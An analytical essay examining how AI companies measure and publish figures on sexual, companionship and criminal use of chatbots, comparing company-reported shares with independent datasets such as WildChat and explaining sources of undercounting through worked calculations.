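Claude first reads each sampled conversation and answers researchers' questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. The tool tallies multiple-choice and numeric answers, but open-ended answers have to be grouped. In the version Tamkin and colleagues described, Claude summarized each conversation in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details, and a second model turned the summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.

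An algorithm called k-means then groups the summaries into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats these last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Claude reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and short description for the cluster. Because a large sample can produce thousands of clusters, Claude also arranges them under broader headings.

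This method allows explicit names for erotica. Anthropic's instructions for naming clusters give "Write fantasy sexual roleplay with octopi and monsters" as a more useful name than "Write erotic content".

The published results were less specific. Tamkin and colleagues charted the ten largest headings for Claude and described three smaller groups of tasks, about dreams and altered states, fantasy role-playing games and traffic flow. They discussed sexual content separately, in a part of the paper about safety. Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes. The paper does not give the size of either cluster, so readers cannot tell how common these requests were.

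The researchers also ran the tool on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations from a website for comparing models, and reported a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. The Claude chart shows no such cluster, which looks suspicious but could plausibly reflect a real difference in use. Many visitors to the comparison site were testing what models would refuse, and sexual use of Claude may have been too rare to reach the top ten.

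### A tool that assumes the worst

Anthropic Insights can also make harmful use look more common than it is. Anthropic warns that its cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". It instructs Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps safety staff find abuse but also catches innocent conversations. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and a cluster's name may describe its worst conversations better than its typical ones.

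The problem is worse when a question doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer. If researchers ask only what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic (2026) adds that Claude can put conversations in misleading categories when a question is poorly worded, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations.

Long conversations can push the results in the same direction. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, yet the tool assigns each conversation to only one cluster. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and found that the main error was leaving out some requests from long conversations, and that Claude typically kept the more harmful ones. A conversation with nine questions about gardening and one about bondage could therefore count as a conversation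 about bondage.

The tool was also less accurate on sensitive material. The researchers had Claude write conversations on known topics, then had the tool sort them. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations under the right heading, but only 84% of those on harmful or unethical topics. They thought this was partly because Claude had been evasive, both when writing the conversations and when sorting them.

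For these reasons, Anthropic says that cluster descriptions can't support strong claims about how common harms are. Even on the same conversations, two runs produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to see what each category contains. OpenAI has such a classifier, but it has no sexual label. Anthropic's tool can describe sexual use in detail, but can't measure it reliably unless researchers ask a direct multiple-choice question about it.

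### Minimum sizes and added noise

Anthropic explains in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that the aggregation thresholds in Anthropic Insights exist to protect privacy, because a description of a very small group might identify someone in it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how to extract private information from the tool, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that would be too small.

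If a cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, it needs only 0.005% of a sample of one million. That threshold can't explain why a report omits a use that makes up even 0.1% of the sample, or 1,000 conversations, as long as those conversations fall into the same cluster.

The tool can split conversations about one subject into many clusters. Suppose it sorted 600 erotic conversations into 15 clusters of 40, one for each fetish. Every cluster would fall below the minimum of 50 conversations, so the report would omit all 600. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small, which keeps the conversations in the data but can group unrelated activities under one vague name. It also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, after outside testers linked one cluster to a well-known open-source project. A higher minimum should improve privacy, but more of the rare uses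 will be left out or end up in mixed clusters.

The threshold limits what Anthropic publishes more than what it can know. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the tool applies no minimum sizes when safety staff use it to look for abuse, and that a small number of authorised employees can trace those results to individual accounts.

OpenAI also protects Signals with differential privacy. This means adding random noise to the counts, so that nobody can work out from the published figures whether a particular message was in the data. The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one message could change the results. A message can add at most 1.5, the maximum weight, to one cell in each of 21 sets of figures. OpenAI combines these into a maximum effect of

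1.5 × √21 ≈ 6.87

and scales the noise to match. With its privacy settings, this comes to a typical error of no more than about two dozen messages in a monthly sample of 100,000. The error is smaller still after OpenAI allows for the privacy that sampling itself provides. Games and role play, at the 0.4% reported in 2025, would account for about 400 messages in such a sample, so the noise would hardly blur it.

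The method also doesn't require OpenAI to combine its 24 labels into seven topics. Each message has only one label, so it would still affect only one cell in a longer table, and the noise in each cell could stay the same. Figures for the smallest labels would be less precise, and rounding would hide the rarest, because OpenAI publishes shares to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI may have other reasons for combining the labels, such as readability.

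### A thousand invented conversations

An example with invented numbers shows how ordinary losses can add up. Suppose people have 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, 100 of them sexual. Users delete 30% of the sexual conversations and 5% of the others. Bans then remove 10% of the remaining sexual conversations and 1% of the remaining others. The company's classifier then files half of the sexual conversations that are left under fiction.

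| Stage | Counted as sexual | Counted as something else | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything users wrote | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After deletions | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| After bans | 63 | 846 | 6.9% |
| After half go under fiction | 31.5 | 878 | 3.5% |

The company has published a figure of 3.5% for something that makes up 10% of use, without anyone lying. The category scheme lowered the figure the most, followed by users' own deletions and then the bans. With other rates, this order could easily change.

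The deletions and bans matter only because they remove a larger share of sexual conversations than of others. After both, 63% of the sexual conversations remain, compared with about 94% of the others, so the ratio of sexual to other conversations falls by a third. Outsiders could reverse the calculation and recover the 10% if they knew those two percentages, but in practice they know neither.

A much simpler disclosure would still help. Suppose the company labelled all the surviving sexual conversations correctly and reported that 63 of the remaining 909, or 6.9%, were sexual. It could add that deletions and bans had removed 91 others, without revealing what those were about. Readers could then work out that the true share of the original 1,000 was between 6.3%, if none of the 91 was sexual, and 15.4%, if all of them were. That range is wide, but readers given only the 6.9% figure could not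 tell how far off it might be.

### Which losses could a company count?

The privacy case is strongest for deleted chats. Someone who deletes an erotic conversation would not expect the company to keep a note that it was erotic. Without classifying any of them, the company could still publish how many conversations users deleted and how many messages it left out because users had opted out or were under 18.

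Privacy is a weaker reason for leaving out banned accounts without giving a total. A company may sensibly want to keep spam and automated traffic out of a study of ordinary people. But it normally knows why it banned an account, so it could publish how many messages it removed for fraud, sexual content and other violations, as long as each group was large enough to protect the people in it.

A company that uses a relevance filter would only have to add the percentage of conversations the filter removed. Business accounts and programming interfaces may involve confidential contracts, but a company can report on them separately, as OpenAI now does for business use. The category scheme removes no conversations, and a company would only have to add a label for sexual use.

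Companies could also publish the total number of conversations in the clusters they dropped for being too small. This carries some risk, because a reader can sometimes work out a hidden figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which users' frustration was low in 70% and medium in 29%, so the remaining one must have been high. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person, group or organisation. When it withheld some clusters from outside researchers in a pilot this year, it published what percentages of them it had removed or altered.

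Anthropic has also said that it does not count findings that embarrass the company as privacy harms. It gives the example of a cluster showing that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners, which it would regard as a research result. By that standard, Anthropic could also publish a total for erotica across all of Claude's users.

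## What do independent records show about sexual and companionship use?

About one in ten English conversations in WildChat is sexually explicit. OpenAI's nearest published category for ChatGPT, games and role play, covers 0.4% of messages, many of which aren't sexual. Most of this 25-fold difference probably comes from who used WildChat's chatbots and why. There is better evidence, some of it from inside OpenAI, that the company's public figures understate how often people discuss their private lives with ChatGPT.

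### What the companies have published

The United Nations University listed "AI is becoming our therapist and companion" as a myth, citing the 0.4% along with the 1.9% that OpenAI's 2025 study gave for relationships and personal reflection. A month before that study came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the proportion of people using ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships", or one-sided attachments, was "very small", according to *ChatGPT's most searched*, a Washington Post story republished by The Nightly. Altman was talking about people, while the study counted messages, so his statement and the study's figures don't confirm each other.

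*What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, a news article, reports that 1.4% of conversations in the same study were for writing fiction. Another 0.4% were for role play. Even if all the fiction and role play was pornographic, it would make up at most about 1.8% of the sampled conversations.

The ceiling probably leaves out requests to make a pasted sex scene bolder, which would likely be counted as editing or critiquing the user's own text, a category that made up 10.6% of conversations. It also leaves out nude pictures and anything OpenAI didn't sample.

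OpenAI has since published much more data, but no newer figures for role play or relationships. Version 3.0 of Signals, from October 2026, covers a million messages a month, ten times the earlier sample. The classifier now has 23 labels, but OpenAI still publishes only the seven broad topics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files and found that Writing fell from 34.1% of messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, while images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. These topics don't show whether erotica has become more or less common, since the fall in Writing could mean fewer erotic stories or just fewer emails.

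Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% for romantic or sexual roleplay left out requests for stories. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a press profile of the Anthropic team that built Clio, mentions "explicit pornographic stories with graphic sexual content" among the most "inconvenient truths" the team has released. Some people therefore use Claude for pornographic stories, but there is no figure for how common they are.

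Microsoft's research, like OpenAI's topics, doesn't separate out sexual use. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) sorts 686,722 conversations with Bing Copilot from 2024 into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. Sexual chat would presumably count as leisure, along with hobbies and games. Two-thirds of the 54,841 users had at least one leisure conversation, but that figure is little help in estimating how many had sexual ones.

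### A figure OpenAI did not release

On 29 November 2026 The New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with the newspaper. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (Sky TG24, 2026) gives the same figures, but both articles cover the same document, so they are one piece of evidence.

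Nearly half of 15% is about 7% of all conversations, almost four times the 1.9% that OpenAI published for relationships and personal reflection. The gap is probably due mainly to differences in the categories, though use may also have grown since mid-2025, when the data for OpenAI's 2025 study ended. Counting conversations rather than messages probably explains little of it, because that study took one message per conversation.

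The Times followed Kyle, a Manhattan hedge-fund worker who used ChatGPT and Claude for much of his dating life. He had the chatbots polish his profile on the dating app Hinge, interpret messages from dates, and draft appeals after Hinge banned him. Under OpenAI's public classification scheme, the profile would probably count as editing and the appeals as personal messages, both of which fall under Writing. Only the requests to interpret messages have a good chance of counting as relationships.

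The 1.9% may therefore be a correct count for a narrow label, but it is misleading as an answer to a broad question, which is how the United Nations University used it. The internal figure of 7% can't be read as the share of use for companionship, because asking ChatGPT about a boyfriend is different from treating it as a boyfriend. It also doesn't show how much of the advice concerned sex.

### What a filter for work leaves out

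The AI Observatory, which Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead, tries to provide figures that don't depend on the companies. It pools 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025, as Guo reported in August 2026. MINT Research's newsletter *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) gives a fuller account and lists the seven collections the conversations came from, including WildChat, two collections from websites where people compare models, and several of chats that users had shared online. The researchers labelled each conversation for 145 features, covering its topic, style and any sensitive content.

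They then applied Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations to this pool and found that it would drop 48% of the conversations. MINT Research reports that sexual content appeared in 16.7% of the dropped conversations, compared with 2.4% "in Anthropic's analysis".

That phrase could refer to the conversations Anthropic's method would keep, or to Anthropic's own data about Claude. The first reading is much likelier. The Observatory's labels are its own, and its researchers could not have applied them to Claude's private logs. If the lower figures do describe the kept conversations, the shares for the whole pool follow from a weighted average. For sexual content this is

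0.48 × 16.7% + 0.52 × 2.4% ≈ 9.3%

and the dropped conversations account for 8.0 of those 9.3 points, or about 87%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two kinds of content that MINT Research lists. The last two columns hold only on this reading.

| Content | Share of dropped conversations | Comparison figure | Share of the whole pool | Part of it that the filter drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
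| Sexual | 16.7% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 87% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% | 16.1% | 82% |
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

If the filter ignored content, it would drop 48% of the conversations on every topic. It drops only slightly more than 48% of those about health and relationships, but almost all of the sexual ones. On the less likely reading, the weighted average is not valid, but the dropped sexual conversations alone would still make up at least 8% of the pool.

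A filter for work should remove most erotica, so this doesn't show that Anthropic built it to hide sexual use. Guo presented the 48% as a difference in scope. But quoting a share of the conversations left after filtering as a share of everything people do with Claude is misleading. If 1% of conversations on Claude were sexual, and the filter treated them as it treated the Observatory's, sexual content would make up only about 0.25% of what remained.

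Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond. Anthropic's answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why so few of those questions have been about sex. David Widder of the University of Texas at Austin, who was not involved in the project, told Guo that separate company reports are hard to compare and that a single view across all categories makes comparison easier.

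The 9.3% is still a poor estimate of overall sexual use. The researchers acknowledge that their collections differ in who contributes and how the conversations become public, so the pool doesn't represent all use of AI. For example, visitors to a site for comparing models often try to provoke the models. The pool also contains WildChat conversations, so its figure is close to WildChat's own 10% partly because the two share data.

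### Erotica in WildChat

Gupta and colleagues first used a word list to set aside English WildChat conversations that were unlikely to be fiction. They then had the model o4-mini read the first three exchanges of the rest and decide whether the user was asking for fiction, fanfiction or sexually explicit material. Of 573,453 conversations, 195,271 (34%) asked for fiction and 57,724 (10%) were sexually explicit.

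To check the model, the three researchers read 300 random conversations themselves. When the model called a conversation explicit it was right 84% of the time, but it found only 69% of the conversations that the researchers considered explicit. The misses outnumber the false alarms, so the real share should be higher:

10.1% × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 12%

A sample of 300 would contain only about 35 explicit conversations, so this correction is rough. The model would also have missed chats that turned sexual after the third exchange.

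Gupta and colleagues also classed 52,231 of the 57,724 explicit conversations, or nine in ten, as requests for fiction. That share may be too high, because the initial word list could have removed explicit conversations that weren't stories. If Anthropic's users resemble WildChat's in this respect, a study of Claude that leaves out stories will miss a large part of the erotica. It will miss less than nine-tenths, because the researchers counted roleplay as fiction and Anthropic kept roleplay in its study.

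Two percent of the people who asked for fiction had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimated the number of users at 10,082 by grouping internet addresses from the same area that sent very similar prompts. Two percent of that is about 200 people, who would have had more than 150,000 conversations in total. Some asked for versions of the same story repeatedly for months.

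Fiction's share drops to 7.1% when each user counts only once, because a small group of users accounts for much of it. If explicit conversations are just as concentrated, their share would fall from 10% to about 2%, though they could easily be more or less concentrated than fiction in general. Either way, the 10% figure describes a couple of hundred enthusiasts better than it describes ordinary users.

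Enthusiasts are still part of a company's traffic, and Gupta and colleagues think similar people are probably using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But WildChat seems to have unusually many of them. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Hicke and Tomlinson, who found that power users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Bing Copilot conversations.

### Fiction as a test of the sample

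Comparing how much fiction appears in WildChat and in OpenAI's figures helps separate WildChat's peculiarities from gaps in OpenAI's reporting. Fiction makes up 34% of WildChat by Gupta and colleagues' count, which includes roleplay. That is about 19 times OpenAI's combined figure of 1.8% for fiction and roleplay. OpenAI has no obvious reason to hide that people write murder mysteries with ChatGPT, so the difference is probably due to who the users are.

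If OpenAI's figure of 1.8% is about right, WildChat overstates fiction's share of ChatGPT conversations roughly nineteenfold. About 27% of WildChat's fiction is explicit. If the same were true of fiction across ChatGPT, explicit stories and roleplay would make up roughly 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. On this estimate, nearly all of the difference between WildChat's 10% and OpenAI's 0.4% comes from WildChat's higher overall share of fiction.

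The 0.5% is only an order-of-magnitude guess. It assumes that ChatGPT's fiction is as erotic as WildChat's, which is doubtful because about 200 people wrote most of WildChat's fiction. The two sources also cover different periods, with the WildChat conversations dating from April 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI's fiction figure could also be too low if people delete erotic stories more often than other stories. If deletions and bans removed half of ChatGPT's erotic conversations and no others, the true share would be about 1%, still a tenth of WildChat's.

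### Emotional support in donated conversations

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which 65,689 American adults volunteered as members of a research panel. Health, broadly defined, was the subject of 22% of the conversations. Emotional support made up 20% of those, or about 4.4% of all conversations.

That is more than twice OpenAI's 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection. The two categories overlap only partly, since a person grieving for a parent wants support but may not be discussing a relationship. The panel covers only Americans and starts about when OpenAI's 2025 data end. But it covers ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so it is a better comparison for OpenAI's figures than data from a free chatbot on a website for machine-learning enthusiasts.

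The Rutgers figures also show that assigning each conversation only one subject can greatly undercount subjects that come up in passing. When a model had to choose one main subject for each conversation, health and medicine came to 10.2%. When a classifier looked for health in every conversation, the figure was 22%, or about 17.6% excluding emotional support. Sex may be undercounted even more than health, because it so often comes up within a story or a conversation about a relationship.

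The Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, did its own analysis of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025. It found that emotional conversations were common and that users often shared highly personal details. In more than 10% of chats, people mused about abstract topics, such as the nature of reality or their ideas for medical breakthroughs.

Companionship use seems to be growing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed participants' ChatGPT conversations over time and found that they increasingly treated it as a companion and disclosed more personal data and more kinds of it. The chatbot also described itself in human terms more often. In the Observatory's WildChat data, conversations grew longer and included more small talk between 2023 and 2025, which the researchers also read as growing companionship. Conversations may have grown longer because newer models can handle longer tasks,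 but that is a weaker explanation for the increase in small talk.

An unrepresentative group can still reveal a trend if its bias stays roughly constant. These findings are therefore more useful as a warning that older figures may be out of date than as estimates of how common companionship use is. OpenAI's figures of 1.9% and 0.4% cover a period that ended in mid-2025, and the categories they measure may no longer be small.

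Sexual use, by contrast, may have declined, at least in public data. Sensitive exchanges in WildChat became less frequent over the same years, possibly because of stronger safeguards. People whose requests kept being refused may also have switched to products that allow erotica, in which case the use would have moved elsewhere rather than declined.

### Bias in both directions

WildChat attracted people who wanted erotica. It was free, required no account and didn't have the usual usage limits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some users lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and that others may have been more interested in pushing the model towards explicit or prohibited content. The hosts stored no names and only a scrambled version of each internet address, which is an advantage for someone who doesn't want erotic stories in their own ChatGPT history.

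The consent notices on the same website must also have put some people off. Users had to consent twice, and the second notice said plainly that their data might be published or shared. People who wanted to type a sexual fantasy had more reason to leave at that point than people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Some users probably clicked through without reading the notice.

Suppose the free, anonymous site made erotic conversations ten times as likely to end up in WildChat as others, relative to their share on ChatGPT, and the notices then deterred half of them. The net effect would be a fivefold excess, so a 10% share in WildChat would correspond to about 2% on ChatGPT. If the notices had been the only influence, the same 10% would correspond to about 18%. Nobody has measured either effect directly, but the nineteenfold excess of fiction suggests that the site's attraction had a much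 stronger effect than the notices.

Two other kinds of collection, published chat links and histories donated by panel members, are probably more likely to understate sexual use than to overstate it. People who publish links choose which chats to share, and few would choose their own erotica. Panel members who hand over a full history have less control over which conversations are included, but they know that researchers will analyse them, and someone with a lot to hide can decline to join.

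Cleaned datasets may also contain less sexual content than people actually wrote. Public datasets often redact harmful or toxic output and lag behind live use by six to 12 months, according to *sharetrawl* (2026), a collection of 244,484 publicly shared conversations that keeps such output. A filter for toxic text can easily remove erotica. Using labels that came with WildChat, Gupta and colleagues found that 17% of its English conversations were toxic, and that the rate among fiction was 35%.

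Anthropic says WildChat "skews toward casual and creative use, unlike Claude traffic". It gave this explanation after letting outside researchers study Claude conversations in 2026, when some questions that had worked in tests on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it makes WildChat's erotica look irrelevant to Claude. But the Observatory, which has no such interest, also found that people brought more coding to Anthropic's models than to others.

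### How much of the gap is real?

OpenAI publishes no figure for sexual use, but it is probably a small share of conversations. The estimate above puts it around 0.5% in mid-2025. A share near WildChat's 10% would be very hard to reconcile with the 1.8% OpenAI reports for all fiction and role play. It could only be right if OpenAI's classifier put most erotica under other labels or users deleted nearly all of it. The share of messages could be several times higher than the share of conversations if erotic roleplay runs long.

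The share of users is harder to measure, because there are two ways to count them. Counting one conversation per person lowers the share of uses dominated by a few heavy users, as it did for fiction in WildChat. Counting everyone who has ever used the product for a given purpose usually raises that purpose's share. In the Rutgers panel, health and medicine was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. Sexual use of ChatGPT could follow the same pattern, with many people trying it once and a few doing it regularly. Altman's "very small" might then be true of the regular users but not of everyone who has tried it.

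For relationships and emotional support, the gap at OpenAI is smaller as a ratio but better documented. The Rutgers panel suggests a share about twice the published 1.9%, and the internal document suggests nearly four times. Unrepresentative volunteers can't explain the internal figure, since it describes OpenAI's own users. Much of the difference comes from narrow labels, which OpenAI could fix by publishing the broader category its staff already use. Neither source gives a share for people who treat ChatGPT as a partner, like the "AI girlfriend" in OpenAI's instructions to its classifier. The 0.4% remains an upper limit on that use for 2025 only if the classifier labeled such messages as role play.

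Anthropic's figure for sexual roleplay is too low to test well with public data. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 publicly shared conversations on five platforms, includes only 946 with Claude. If Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% is correct, a representative sample of that size would contain about one romantic or sexual roleplay at most. Finding none wouldn't show whether the figure is right, and even three or four might be there only because people like to share odd conversations. The erotic stories that Anthropic excluded are a larger source of uncertainty. They could outnumber the roleplay many times over, as explicit fiction outnumbers other explicit conversations in WildChat, and still be a small part of Claude's use.

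Microsoft gives no figure for sexual use that could be checked against independent records. Its study of Copilot took at most 20 conversations from each user, so such a figure would have been skewed less by enthusiasts like those who dominate WildChat. The study also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, which would have removed people who made one sexual request, were refused and never came back.

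None of the figures from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft represent the rest of the industry, either. Even together, they cover only general-purpose assistants, two of them sold heavily to businesses, and provide almost no information about the products that people choose for sex and company. The Observatory found more social interaction and roleplay with Google's Gemini than with other models, and apps that sell AI companions presumably have even more.

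## Are criminal uses underreported, or publicised?

AI companies publish much more about crime than about erotica. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released detailed accounts of hackers, fraudsters or propagandists who had used AI. These enforcement reports don't give the share of use that is criminal or estimate how much crime the companies miss, so readers can't tell from them whether crime on these products is rare or common.

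### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes, for each scam case, who the users were, how they worked, what they had the model produce and how much harm they did. In one case, romance scammers very likely operating from Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to staff, who pressed them to make larger and larger payments. The network also used ChatGPT for office work, such as daily reports on how much it expected to take from each victim. A few users told ChatGPT what they did, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

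OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI based this mainly on the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify, so the scale is uncertain even in a case this well documented.

OpenAI writes about propaganda more often than fraud. Four of the seven named cases in its February edition are covert influence operations, in which people spread political messages while hiding who they are. Its later reports cover narrower subjects. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two networks that probably originated in China. In August, OpenAI reported a Cambodian scam case, which TechRadar summarised in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Its latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*,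 came out in October and covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russians ran a fake research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

Of the 13 cases OpenAI described on these five occasions, nine were influence operations and three were scams. Fraud almost certainly makes up a larger share of criminal uses than that, and spreading propaganda under a false name isn't a crime everywhere. The mix probably reflects what OpenAI's investigators look for and find interesting.

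Anthropic concentrates more on hacking. Its latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Sexual exploitation is not among them. In one case the report describes, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI at every stage of targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took information belonging to about 200 organisations from a single software supplier.

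Google's series has a wider scope. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that helps companies after they are hacked. The latest edition (16 November 2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, so even a complete count of its cases would not measure crime on Gemini.

### Some numbers without a total

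Anthropic has come closest to giving a count. In a separate analysis, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It described them as a subset of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. The total number of bans was therefore higher, but the analysis doesn't give it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This ratio is reassuring, but OpenAI must have estimated both quantities to produce it. If people checked suspicious messages three million times a month, for example, the ratio would imply at least a million uses for fraud.

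### Do the cases flatter the companies?

Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Critics could object that this selection suits a company selling powerful models. A case in which AI agents carry out nearly all of a data theft makes the model look capable, and the ban at the end makes the company look vigilant. Reporting that a teenager used Claude to write a clumsy threat would not have either effect.

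Google's account of its May edition fits this description well. Google reported the first known case of an attacker exploiting a previously unknown software flaw with what it believed was AI's help, and said its discovery may have prevented a large attack. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the new edition and advertised a Google security product.

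Two of OpenAI's choices look convenient too. In February it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it, although the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations. One of the two Chinese networks OpenAI reported in June had been claiming that AI data centres raise families' electricity bills. OpenAI needs many data centres, so it benefits if readers associate that complaint with foreign propaganda. But it did call the debate legitimate, and the network may have been a good case to publish.

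But companies also publish cases that reflect poorly on them. Anthropic disclosed that the Russian espionage group had been using Claude in its operations. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

Companies also have a good reason to choose unusual cases, because a security team learns more from a new method than from another ordinary phishing email. Anthropic says in *Threat Intelligence* that it publishes criminals' methods to improve the safety of AI models, and the September edition lists signs that other organisations can use to recognise the same attackers. But companies could also publish how many ordinary cases they found.

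A harder objection is that nobody can count undetected crimes. OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2025 edition that much suspicious activity falls into a grey zone, where criminal and innocent requests look the same. For example, a scammer and a shopkeeper might ask for the same translation. OpenAI also finds that offenders increasingly spread their work over several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it.

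The number of conversations a detector flags can differ greatly from the number that involve crime. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve fraud, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent conversations. It will flag about 1,090 conversations, of which roughly 1,000 are innocent. The company could correct for these false alarms by having staff check a sample of the flagged conversations, but that would not reveal the ten frauds the detector missed.

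Companies can use outside tips to roughly estimate how much criminal use their own tools miss. Anthropic finds cases through its own tools, partners and public sources. If partners reported 50 fraudulent accounts and Anthropic's tools had already flagged 30 of them, the tools would seem to catch about 60% of such accounts. That figure would probably be too high, because accounts conspicuous enough for partners to notice are also easier for the tools to catch. Still, readers would learn much more from a rough detection rate and a total number of bans than from case studies. However, criminals might use published detection rates to choose the company least likely to catch them.

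### Counts that the law requires

Companies have much less choice about child sexual abuse material, because they must report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The resulting counts are regular and public, but hard to interpret.

OpenAI's child exploitation reports rose about 80-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The earlier figures in the table come from the news story *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), the 2025 figures from OpenAI, and the latest from its *Trust & transparency* page.

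| First half of | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold in the first of those years, because the average report contained far fewer pieces in 2025 than in 2024. OpenAI may have changed how it bundles material, or the cases may have changed. Either way, the 80-fold figure exaggerates the growth in what OpenAI found.

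ChatGPT also had about four times as many weekly users in August 2025 as a year earlier, so the 23-fold rise in reported content was roughly a sixfold rise per user. New features could account for some of that, since people can upload abuse images only to a product that accepts images. Better detection could account for more. If a company caught 5% of this material one year and 30% the next, its reports would rise sixfold even if users' behaviour didn't change. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes from an actual increase in abuse.

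One user or image can also produce several reports. OpenAI counts an image again when it turns up in another account, and it files supplementary reports on the worst cases.

A low count can also be misleading. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed no reports for 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic filed some, according to NCMEC figures in Futurism's *Grok's Populi*. For 2025, xAI filed more than 135,000. Abuse on Grok is very unlikely to have started only in January 2025, so the zero probably reflected how little xAI was looking for or reporting.

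xAI told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that it had already filed over 127,000 reports by 22 April 2026 (Fernández, 2026). That is about as many as OpenAI filed in the whole first half of the year, although ChatGPT has far more users than Grok. Grok may attract more abuse, or xAI may now search harder or divide what it finds into more reports. Some of the 127,000 may also be old reports that xAI resubmitted in January with missing details added.

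Without those details, police can do little with a report because it doesn't help them find anyone. More than 90% of xAI's reports for 2025 were originally unusable for this reason, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). xAI and NCMEC give different accounts of how the reports were fixed. Fernández wrote that xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting" with NCMEC after hearing of the problem. NCMEC told the committee that it met xAI's staff and then had to take the matter to X Corp., the affiliated company that runs the social network X, before xAI resubmitted the reports.

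### A million reports that said almost nothing about users

The largest AI-related count was mostly an error. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024, and The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon made all of these reports after scanning the data it used to train its models, and none concerned an AI-generated image.

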